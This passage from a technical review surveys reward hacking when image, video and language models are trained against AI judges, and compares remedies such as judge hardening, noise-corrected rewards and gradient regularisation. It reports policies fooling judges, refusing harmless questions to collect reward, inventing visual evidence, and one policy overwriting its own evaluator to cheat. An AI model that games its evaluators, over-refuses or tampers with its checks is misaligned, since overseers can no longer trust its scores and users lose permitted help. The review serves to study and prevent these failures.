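| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% | 3.40 | 0.548 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% | 3.29 | 0.481 |
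| GDRO, step 300 | 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% | 3.42 | 0.570 |

When asked which text was most accurate, people chose a tie 82.6% of the time, so the last rise in reward, from 0.87 to 0.95, probably made little difference to human readers.

The corrected score drops from step 160 to step 400 while the reward is still rising, so it detects the later damage. But it misses the earlier damage. At step 160 it is well above the untrained model's score, although people were already choosing the untrained model's pictures for quality almost twice as often as Flow-GRPO's.

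The result also depends on the number subtracted from û. Wang and colleagues chose 3 because û was mostly between 3 and 4. If they had subtracted 2, step 400 would have scored higher than step 160, and there would have been no warning. A designer should therefore plot the reward and the quality ratings as separate curves.

On a second task, the alignment rating was misleading. The prompts named only objects and their attributes, as in "a photo of two trains", so pictures could lose detail and still match them. Flow-GRPO's pictures became almost flat drawings, but their alignment rating rose from 3.30 to 3.45. Wang and colleagues left alignment out of the corrected score for this task.

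### Different rewards, different faults

The visible fault often shows what the reward measures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained Janus-Pro, another image generator, with several rewards. HPS, a model of human preferences, led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, as in the *Pref-GRPO* experiments. An object detector led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre. *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a generator only for following the prompt. When a prompt just named an object, the generator drew the object's black shadow.

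One fault appeared with every reward that Hong and colleagues tried: broken structure, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, one with such artifacts and one without, and checked which picture each scorer preferred:

| Scorer | Preferred the clean picture | Tie | Preferred the broken picture |
|---|---|---|---|
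| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |

HPS and DeQA were close to chance at telling clean pictures from broken ones, and Aesthetic Score more often gave the higher score to the broken picture. Combining HPS with the object detector made training steadier but didn't remove the artifacts, which makes sense because neither scorer reliably penalises them.

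### How an unscored quality gets worse

Training with EditReward, whose labels cover only instruction-following, led OmniGen2 to change parts of the picture that it should have left alone. Long and colleagues call this content drift. In one of their examples, the instruction was only to replace the text "95" with "123". They demonstrate the drift only with example images, which don't show how common it was. GPT-4.1's rating for semantic consistency did not reveal the drift, since it rose from 6.88 to 7.43 during this training.

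A quality that the reward ignores doesn't have to get worse. It gets worse if the outputs that earn more reward also tend to be worse in that respect. Here is an invented group of edits, with a reward that covers only the instruction:

| | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | Edit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the instruction | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Leaves the rest alone | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Advantage | +1.21 | +0.73 | −0.73 | −1.21 |

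Training makes the first two edits more likely, which are the ones that damage the background. In a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of each edit separately, a small update changes the average of any quality roughly in proportion to its covariance with the advantage. Here the covariance between preservation and the advantage is −1.58, so preservation falls. If it were zero, preservation would only drift at random. A negative covariance is likely in image editing, because bold changes carry out instructions more clearly but also alter the surrounding areas.

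Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-GRPO*, provide measurements of this kind of damage. They tested the editing model FLUX.1-Kontext before and after training with Edit-R1, the method from *UniWorld-V2*, which gives each edit a single score for the whole image:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score on GEdit-Bench | 6.04 | 6.84 |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 22.36 | 19.53 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.639 | 0.589 |
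| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.201 | 0.236 |

The last three rows compare the edited image with the source, and all three measures got worse while the headline score improved. PSNR measures pixel differences on a logarithmic scale, and a drop of 2.83 means the squared error almost doubled. SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look.

Adding source preservation to the reward can cause the opposite failure. In *MT-EditFlow*, Zhao and colleagues gave equal weight to carrying out the instruction and to consistency with the source. An unchanged image therefore earned half the maximum reward, and the policy learned to return the source image almost untouched. Its semantic score fell from 8.15 to 0.94, while its perceptual quality score rose from 7.86 to 8.71 because an untouched photograph has no editing artifacts.

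Scoring preservation also doesn't help much if the judge scores it badly. *PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen-Image-2.1 with five existing reward models, including two versions of EditScore, which scores preservation explicitly. GPT-6.1-Sol then rated how well each policy avoided unrequested changes. On both versions of GEdit-Bench, four of the five policies scored lower than the model had before training. For object removal, training with UnifiedReward lowered this score from 8.79 to 7.45.

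Li and colleagues' own reward model raised the overall preservation score from 8.86 to 8.99 on one version and from 8.83 to 9.02 on the other. However, they don't report a score for how well the edits follow the instructions, so part of the gain could come from the policy editing less.

A judge that covers both qualities can still fail late in a run. Long and colleagues saw reward hacking in their 1,000-step run with SpatialReward and kept the checkpoint from step 800.

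### Policies that answer questions about images

A policy that reads images can write answers that sound as though they are based on the picture when they aren't. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, with Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The policy had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, each paired with an image. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B served as the gold measure.

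Three kinds of hacking can fool the judge. In decision hacking, the policy refuses questions it should answer. In evidence hacking, it mentions objects to look as if it has used the image. In reward-form hacking, it repeats whatever template gets the highest reward, regardless of the question.

The simplest reward checked only whether the policy refused. On risky questions, a refusal scored +3 and an answer −3. On harmless questions, a refusal scored −1.5 and an answer +1.5. About 64% of the training questions were harmless, but refusing everything would still average +0.12, compared with −0.12 for answering everything (before small adjustments for length and repetition). The reward therefore favoured refusal whenever the policy couldn't tell the two types apart.

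Yao and colleagues use four metrics, which compare the trained policy with the fine-tuned model it started from:

- Reward hacking rate (RHR) = share of the trained policy's answers that the gold measure labels as hacking
- Newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) = the same share, but only among answers that earn more reward than the starting model's answer to the same question
- Reward–oracle gap (ROG) = average of (trained policy's gold score − starting model's gold score), with both scores from 0 to 10
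- Worse rate (WR) = share of questions on which the trained policy's gold score is lower than the starting model's

Suppose the gold measure labels 40 of 200 answers as hacking, so the RHR is 20%. If 80 of the 200 earned more reward than before training and 24 of those 80 are hacking, the NRFR is 30%. Yao and colleagues found that the NRFR was higher than the RHR in several settings and concluded that training creates new failures. This result shows that the reward favours hacking, but the NRFR doesn't measure whether the starting model's answer was also hacking, so a designer has to label both answers to show that a failure is new.

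These are the hacking rates on questions with clear labels:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal check only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With word overlap with a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With a keyword check for visual evidence as well | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but the simplest reward still wasn't a good one at 32 billion parameters. The policy trained with it scored lower than the starting model on 54.9% of the test questions, though those lower-scoring answers weren't necessarily all hacking. With 320 questions, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the true figure could be just under half. The average score also fell, by 0.64 points. With the reference answers, the average rose by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of answers still got worse.

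Adding ambiguous questions increased hacking. With the simplest reward, which gave +2 for refusing an ambiguous question and +0.5 for answering it, the smallest model's hacking rate rose to 48.1%.

#### Keyword checks and a vision-language judge

The keyword check gave a bonus for naming objects from a list prepared for each image. The lists averaged about 19 objects, and an answer could earn the bonus by mentioning them without using them. The bonus grew with the square root of the share mentioned, so the first few objects named added the most. The check also penalised words found in neither the list nor the reference answer, but hacking still rose by 2.2 to 3.4 points at every model size. Each rise is within the margin of error, but a rise at every size is less likely to be due to chance.

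In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a vision-language judge that assessed whether the image supported the answer's claims. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that a visual check helps only if it is reliable. This is plausible, but the second experiment used chart questions instead of safety questions, so the judge wasn't the only difference. The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, which was also their gold measure for the safety questions. If it graded the chart answers too, the policy may partly have learned to satisfy its evaluator.

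#### The choice of algorithm

Yao and colleagues also compared training algorithms using a deliberately bad reward, which paid +5 for one exact refusal sentence and usually −1 for anything else. GRPO had a hacking rate of 48–53%. RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, had a rate of 67–68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping, fell from 67.2% with the smallest model to 45.5% with the 8-billion-parameter model.

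They recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable. But GRPO raised the reward most slowly in the 2-billion-parameter runs, so it might have become equally bad with more steps. A fairer test would compare the algorithms at the same level of reward.

### Video answers that ignore the order of events

A model may be able to answer a question about a video from the question's wording or a single frame. If the reward checks only the answer, the policy scores no higher for using the rest of the video. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward weighted 90% on correctness and 10% on format. Xu tested it on 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of events, asking each one with the normal video and again with its frames shuffled, and measured how often the answer stayed the same.

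For the first 16 steps, about 75–78% of answers stayed the same after the shuffling. The share was rising steeply by about step 24 and levelled off at about 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve. Accuracy after the rise was 82%, and about 95% of the correct answers stayed the same after the shuffling. A designer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change.

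Three-quarters of the answers didn't depend on the order of the frames even before the rise, so training strengthened an existing tendency. The test also can't show that the policy made no use of the video, because shuffling leaves every frame intact.

Xu then subtracted a penalty whenever an answer was correct and stayed the same after shuffling:

| Penalty | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy |
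|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

Xu interprets the lost accuracy as correct guesses that the policy had made without following the video. The reward design could also explain the drop. With a penalty of 1, a correct answer gets 0 if it stays correct when the frames are shuffled, while a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1. The policy therefore gets more reward for a wrong answer than for a correct one that doesn't depend on frame order, even if a single frame is enough to answer the question.

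The timing of the penalty also mattered. When Xu added it before the sudden rise and trained for 50 more steps, the share of unchanged answers fell to 60%, but the share stayed between 78% and 88% when Xu added it afterwards. This is a good reason to test for shortcuts within the first 20 steps.

### Visual checks to run beside the reward

Besides the measurements recommended for text, four checks can reveal these failures. Each checkpoint should use the same held-out prompts and, for image generators, the same starting noise, so that differences between checkpoints come from training.

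**Similarity of unedited regions.** For image editing, Xu, Li and colleagues use a segmentation model to find the object that the instruction mentions, in both the source and the edited image. They combine the two areas into one mask and compare only the pixels outside it. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a simple version is

similarity = 1 − average absolute difference outside the mask

A designer can supplement pixel similarity in the unedited area with SSIM and LPIPS, which respond to changes in structure and appearance. A falling similarity curve is an early sign of content drift, but the average can hide small faults. If a face covers 1% of the unedited area and its pixels change by 0.3 on average, similarity falls by only 0.003. The designer should also record the worst small region in each image. Pixel similarity can also wrongly penalise necessary changes, such as a new shadow, and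 it is useless when the instruction is to restyle the whole picture.

The biggest weakness of rewarding similarity between the source and edited images is that an untouched copy gets a perfect score. *ProductConsistency* (2026) rewarded an editing policy for keeping a product's features similar in the two images. The policy got better automatic scores than those trained with the other rewards tested, but it had learned to reproduce the input image. Any chart of these scores should therefore also show the share of outputs that are nearly identical to the source.

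**A separate quality measure** serves the same purpose as the second judge for text, with a separate curve for each quality it rates. It can detect a broad decline, as UnifiedReward did by step 400 of the Flow-GRPO run. But many quality scorers miss broken objects, and a high score can also mean that the policy has stopped editing. Before relying on a scorer, a designer can test it on a few hundred pairs of clean and broken pictures, as Hong and colleagues did.

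People should compare outputs from early and late checkpoints without knowing which is which, as with text. For edits, they also need to see the source image, or they may not notice that the background has changed. Asking separately about whether the edit follows the instruction, whether the rest of the image is unchanged, and overall quality makes it easier to find the fault. The GDRO study used twenty prompts, which is enough to find a fault that affects most pictures but not a rare one. Comparing pictures in pairs can hide a loss of variety, so people should also look at a page of outputs from each checkpoint.

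**Answers with the image removed.** For a policy that answers questions, the designer can replace the image with a blank one and measure accuracy again. Xu cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which policies did as well or better without the images. Here is an invented example:

| | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 42% |
| After training | 70% | 63% |

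Accuracy rose by 10 points with the image but by 21 without it, so the policy has probably learned to guess better from the wording. It may still use the image when there is one. To test this, the designer can swap in a similar image that makes a different answer correct and see whether the policy's answer changes. For video, shuffling the frames tests whether the policy uses their order.

Even a policy that passes these tests can invent visual evidence. Yao and colleagues show an example in which the policy answered a chart question correctly but described details that weren't in the chart. Only comparing the written explanation with the image would reveal this.

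## Repairing the judge or limiting the optimisation

Going back to an earlier checkpoint isn't enough to fix a failed run, because the same judge will probably reward the same fault again. The designer also has to change the judge, the way its scores enter the update, or how far the policy can move. The right change depends on the fault. For example, judges that draw boxes or learn from altered answers help when the judge has been missing details, and averaged scores or win rates help when its scores are coarse or noisy.

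### Wrong outputs that the policy can trigger

The most direct repair, called judge hardening, is to collect wrong outputs that the judge accepts, label them as wrong and fine-tune the judge on them. Gupta and Joshi describe a test by Li, Wu and Liu, who searched a judge's output probabilities for tokens that made it accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge on these tokens by training a small set of added weights.

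Over ten runs, the mean number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The mean fell much further, probably because a few collapsed runs had produced most of the false positives. Hardening prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets.

But when the researchers searched for new tokens, the hardened judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers containing them. If the judge accepts about 21% of all outputs, as on Lyu and colleagues' hard problems, a pattern accepted 31% of the time could still spread, but one accepted 8.75% of the time couldn't. A designer should therefore repeat the exposure audit with the hardened judge and check that it doesn't reject more correct answers than before.

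Zhao, Liu and colleagues produced examples more easily by cutting real solutions short and labelling the fragments as wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the false-positive rate on empty answers to 0.1%, but nobody in that study trained a policy with the resulting judge. Changing the judge's form may also help. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the policy exploited a fine-tuned judge that wrote its verdict as text, but not one that returned only a classification.

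### Retraining the judge on current outputs

Hardening the judge before training addresses the faults that a search finds, but the policy may find others during training. The trainer can address these by regularly sampling the policy's current outputs, getting gold labels for them and retraining the judge on a mixture of new and old examples. *DeepSeekMath* reported that its policy improved over two such rounds, mostly in the first. The rounds also trained the policy further, so the result doesn't show how much the newer judge contributed.

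Indirect evidence suggests that updating the judge during training would help. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models trained on the policy's own outputs ranked those outputs more accurately than models trained on other outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that a reward model for individual reasoning steps lost accuracy during the policy's training when it was not updated.

The main problem with retraining the judge is how quickly it can be exploited. The false-positive rates of the weakest judges in Wang's study rose substantially within 13 to 20 steps, so retraining every 100 steps would be too infrequent to prevent this. Labelling 400 outputs every 20 steps of a 500-step run would take 10,000 labels. A stronger model could supply them, but it would then stop being an independent gold measure.

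### How often a trusted check must replace the judge

If a trusted check is too expensive to run at every step, the trainer can run it at intervals. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic problems, in runs of 500 steps with 256 answers per step.

Using the correct checker once every 10 steps was enough to prevent the plateaus in accuracy that some errors had caused, though the policy learned more slowly. Other errors had caused a collapse, which sparse checks delayed only slightly. Preventing the collapse required using the correct checker every two steps, on 64,000 of the run's 128,000 answers.

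Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the faulty checker accepted every answer and the policy learned only from the trusted steps.

The remaining habit may be harmless if the trigger is a word such as "Certainly", but not if the trigger is itself a fault, such as self-praise. If preventing a collapse requires checking half of the outputs, the designer should also consider a shorter run that uses only the trusted check.

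### Random errors with known rates

If a judge's errors are random and their rates are known, the trainer can correct for them on average. Let F be the false-positive rate and N the false-negative rate, so that Youden's index J is 1 − F − N. For a reward r of 1 or 0, the simplest correction is

corrected reward = (r − F) / J

The judge accepts a share 1 − N of correct outputs, so their average corrected reward is (1 − N − F) / J, which is 1. It accepts a share F of wrong outputs, so their average corrected reward is (F − F) / J, which is 0. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, an accepted output gets about 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.5. These averages are correct even though individual outputs can still get the wrong reward.

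GRPO's normalisation cancels this correction, because subtracting the group's mean removes F and dividing by the standard deviation removes J. If the judge accepts two of eight outputs, the accepted outputs get an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected ones get −0.58, with or without the correction. The trainer must therefore apply the correction after normalising, or change the normalisation.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* has two versions. One omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the other divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. When half the outputs are wrong, the second version raises the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong outputs from 1.22 to 2 for the judge in the example, the same as for a perfect judge.

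The correction adds no information about which outputs are correct, and it enlarges the noise as much as the signal. Without the division, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate. It also weakens any KL penalty relative to the reward.

The reported gains are hard to interpret. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school mathematics after training with two real reward models:

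| Reward model | No correction | Correction with the usual division | Correction with the adjusted division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47% | 72.82% | 79.12% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37% | 73.13% | 75.18% |

By the algebra above, the first two columns report results for the same training method, so the 3.65-point difference between them must come from chance or numerical details. *Noise-corrected GRPO* instead treats the drop to 72.82% as evidence that the division needs adjusting. The gains of 2.65 and 2.81 points in the last column could also come from chance or numerical details.

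The largest gain with a real reward model was 6.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B without the division. With artificial errors, the same policy did better with corrected rewards (71.04%) than with error-free ones (65.69%), so the correction must have done more than remove the effect of the errors.

The method also needs labels to estimate the error rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* set aside 20% of the training problems for this, and made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. These may be easier for a judge to reject than the policy's real mistakes, in which case the estimate of F would be too low. Gupta and Joshi describe a correction by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false-negative rate. The trainer estimates this rate during the run by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small model. With real verifiers, the correction improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

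More computation doesn't seem to substitute for better rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models with artificial errors in the rewards and found that the accuracy gap remained even with many more answers per prompt.

### Errors that match the policy's own mistakes

The correction multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it can't change which outputs training favours. When errors are random, the average direction is already right. But a reference answer may be wrong in a way that matches the policy's most common mistake. Suppose eight of 16 answers make that mistake, while four are correct and four are wrong in other ways. The mistake then gets an advantage of +1 and the correct answers get −1, and the correction can't reverse those signs. The error doesn't average out either, because the same mistake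 earns the reward every time the question is used.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the reference answers. They started from an existing set of such answers but found that many were actually correct. Removing 16.4% of the set left 12,769 problems.

The policy earned 149% more reward with these wrong references than with correct ones, because it already favoured the wrong answers. But its final accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower. When half the references were wrong, the correction by Cai and colleagues didn't consistently beat ordinary GRPO, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. Four other modified algorithms didn't consistently beat GRPO either.

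Correcting the references did work. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals. One person proposed each correction and another checked it, so correcting a large dataset this way would take a lot of work. An AI judge that makes the same mistakes as the policy would cause the same problem, which is a reason to choose a judge from a different model family.

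### Rule checkers that reject too much

A hybrid checker uses a model to recheck every answer the rules reject, so that correct ones can be recovered. In tests by Huang and colleagues, this raised the share of correct answers that were accepted by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. Gupta and Joshi report that the trained policy gained 2.3 points and that training took 25.7% longer. *TinyV* (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier in the same way and gained 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each step taking 6% longer.

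The risk is that the model sees almost every wrong answer, since the rules reject them all, so the hybrid has nearly the same false-positive rate as the model alone. The earlier measurements on MATH-500 show how much this can matter. If the language-model verifier accepts 83.8% of the correct answers that the rules reject, as it did of correct answers overall, the results are:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
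|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Hybrid | 98.3% | 33.6% | 0.65 |

This hybrid would be worse than the rules alone. It raises J only if the model's false-positive rate is below 8.7%, the share of correct answers the model recovers. On general science questions, where the rules reject 42% to 65% of correct answers, this limit would be about 35% to 54%. *TinyV* doesn't report its verifier's false-positive rate. Even a low average false-positive rate wouldn't make a hybrid safe, since Huang and colleagues used a hybrid in the run where the policy learned to write gibberish.

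*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reversed the arrangement so that the judge scores only answers that pass the rule-based check. The judge, a 20-billion-parameter model, grades the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. The trainer normalises these scores among the accepted answers and adds the result to the usual advantage for correctness. A wrong answer therefore can't gain anything from the judge's score, and the policy can still learn from groups in which every answer is correct.

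On a set of olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy peaked at 46.3% with the rules alone and reached 51.3% with the combined advantage. With the judge's scores as the only reward, it reached 44.0% by step 300, but then the model wrote longer and longer answers until its accuracy fell to 2.4%. Across five model configurations and six benchmarks, the combined method did better in 28 of 30 comparisons.

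Correct answers that the rules reject still get no reward, and the judge's mistakes can still matter among the answers they accept. Suppose six of eight answers are correct, and the judge gives five of them a 1 and the sixth a 0.5. The sixth then gets a total advantage of −1.66, almost as low as the −1.73 of a wrong answer.

### Judges that can't see enough

Some judges fail because their input doesn't show whether the task succeeded. This is a common problem with agents that operate software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of what matters, such as files and database records, may not be visible on the screen. A judge that reads only screenshots may therefore miss it.

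Suppose an agent has to order a book, and its last screenshot shows "Order placed". The judge can't tell from that whether the agent ordered the right edition, but it could find out by opening the order history. Alternatively, the trainer could require evidence and give the reward only if the database contains the right order. The survey recommends evidence such as page addresses, form contents and completed transactions, but warns that this evidence may be incomplete and that agents may still find ways to exploit it.

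In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), Zhuge and colleagues let a judge inspect the files that programming agents produced. It agreed with human evaluators more closely than an ordinary language-model judge, but they used it to evaluate agents, not to train them. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verification for agents up to September 2026, so how reliable such a judge remains when used as a reward is unknown.

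Probing makes each score slower and more expensive, and the judge needs a separate copy of the environment so that it doesn't change what it is checking. The policy must also be unable to tamper with the evidence. In one experiment covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a policy that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts. The researchers then found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied cheating, and lowered the advantages of outputs with that pattern. Cheating fell to 24.9%, but the policy still solved only 12.0% of the problems. Securing the environment is probably better, since it cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% in a test of tool-using agents without reducing task success.

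### Optimisation that outruns the judge

If nobody can improve the judge, the designer can limit how hard the policy optimises the judge's scores. The simplest way is to stop training early. In the run that Tan and colleagues trained on the judge's scores alone, stopping at step 300 would have kept an accuracy of 44.0%, close to the 46.3% peak with rule-based rewards. Early stopping requires only the gold measurements needed to choose the checkpoint, but it also ends any useful learning.

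A KL penalty may not prevent reward hacking, and it can hinder learning when the reward is accurate. In a variant called reference resets, the current policy regularly replaces the reference model, so the penalty doesn't hold the policy near its starting point for the whole run.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose penalising steepness instead of distance. Their argument is that a good answer should still earn a high score after a small change, while a trick often depends on exact details. Exploiting a judge should therefore often lead to a sharp peak in the reward. They maximise

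expected reward − γ × (size of its gradient)²

where the gradient shows how the expected reward changes with the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update has three steps:

1. Calculate the gradient g at the current parameters.
2. Move the parameters a small distance ε × g, and calculate the gradient g′ there, using the same outputs.
3. Return to the original parameters and update them with g minus a multiple of (g′ − g) / ε, which steers the policy away from steep regions.

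This increased the policy update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds, so the total rose by only about 1%.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on grade-school mathematics with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. These are the policies' accuracies on new problems:

| Method | 0.5B policy, AI judge | 1.5B policy, AI judge | 0.5B policy, rules | 1.5B policy, rules |
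|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a limit, the policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularisation worked better than the KL penalty in every column. Even with gradient regularisation, the policies trained with the AI judge stayed 15 and 8 points behind those trained with rule-based rewards and the same regularisation. The 0.5-billion-parameter results are averages of three runs, but the 1.5-billion-parameter results come from single runs.

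The method also helped with learned reward models. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with it won 59.2% of comparisons with reference responses, compared with 52.8% for one trained with a KL penalty. But GPT-4.1-Nano provided the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged the final comparisons, so the policy may partly have learned GPT-4.1-Nano's particular preferences.

Reference resets gave less consistent results. On a summarisation task, they raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1% but didn't improve a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

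The mathematical argument assumes a policy with continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually, and neither assumption fits mathematics answers well. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a flat region where the judge is wrong, though they know of no reward with such a region. The checker that accepted any answer containing "python" seems to be such a reward. Once every answer contains the word, every reward is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the penalty has no effect.

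In the runs without a limit, the gradient grew when reward hacking began. A rising gradient is therefore an extra warning sign that takes little compute to track, but a small gradient doesn't mean the policy is safe.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A policy may find it harder to fool several judges than one. The trainer can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when they disagree:

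reward = mean score − λ × standard deviation of the scores

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here are three invented outputs scored by three judges, with λ set to 0.5:

| | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good output | 5, 6, 6 | 5.67 | 5 | 5.43 |
| Fools one judge | 10, 4, 4 | 6.00 | 4 | 4.59 |
| Fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9.00 | 9 | 9.00 |

The penalty and the lowest score correct the error of a single judge, but neither helps when all the judges make the same mistake. In 2023, Coste and colleagues showed that combining several reward models cautiously reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles helped more when their members were pretrained separately, but that some hacking remained because the members shared errors.

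A formula for the effective number of independent judges shows how quickly the benefit runs out. For n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this formula, the nine frontier judges that were worth about two independent votes had a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes. Each extra judge also adds the full compute of another score.

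More sophisticated ways of combining verdicts gave mixed results. In one study, they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. In another, they beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two kinds of empty answer. Neither study used the combined verdicts in training. A few judges from different developers are therefore better value than many from the same family.

### Debate as a source of reward

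In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In training, the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), hoping that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Debate can point the judge to a fault it would have missed alone, much as a verifier's checks do in image editing.

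In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debates on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive by picking their best arguments, without training them on the verdicts. In the same year, Arnesen and colleagues did train debaters to win, and the judge became more accurate.

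Both studies measured whether judges reached the right answer. Neither tested whether debate prevents reward hacking when a policy learns an ordinary task from the verdicts, and debate isn't among the ten families of remedies in the survey by Gupta and Joshi. When debate verdicts are the reward, the policy can learn to persuade the judge instead of being right. Qwen3-8B, for example, accepted far more wrong answers when it saw the reasoning behind them. Two debaters based on the same model may also overlook the same fault. Each comparison takes several long model calls, so debate is probably best for a few difficult cases.

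### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts wrong outputs that the policy can produce | Fine-tune the judge on discovered failures | Moderate: it prevented eight collapses, but with only one pair of policy and judge |
| New tricks appear during training | Retrain the judge on current outputs | Weak: mostly indirect |
| The judge is exploitable, but an expensive trusted check exists | Use the trusted check at intervals | Moderate: controlled tests, but only on arithmetic |
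| Random errors have known rates | Correct the gradient | Moderate for artificial errors, weak for real judges |
| Reference answers are wrong | Correct the references | Strong: clear gains for five models |
| Rules reject correct answers | Ask a model about the rejections | Moderate: small gains in two studies, with a risk of exploitation |
| The judge rewards impressive wrong answers | Let it score only answers that the rules accept | Fairly strong for mathematics |
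| The judge can't see the outcome | Let it probe the environment, or require evidence | Weak for training |
| The policy outruns the judge | Stop early | Strong if a gold measure is available |
| The policy outruns the judge | KL penalty | Mixed |
| The policy outruns the judge | Gradient regularisation | Promising: one study, with policies of up to 3 billion parameters |
| Judges make different mistakes | Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | Moderate, but it can't correct shared mistakes |
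| The judge can't assess an answer alone | Debate | Weak as a reward |
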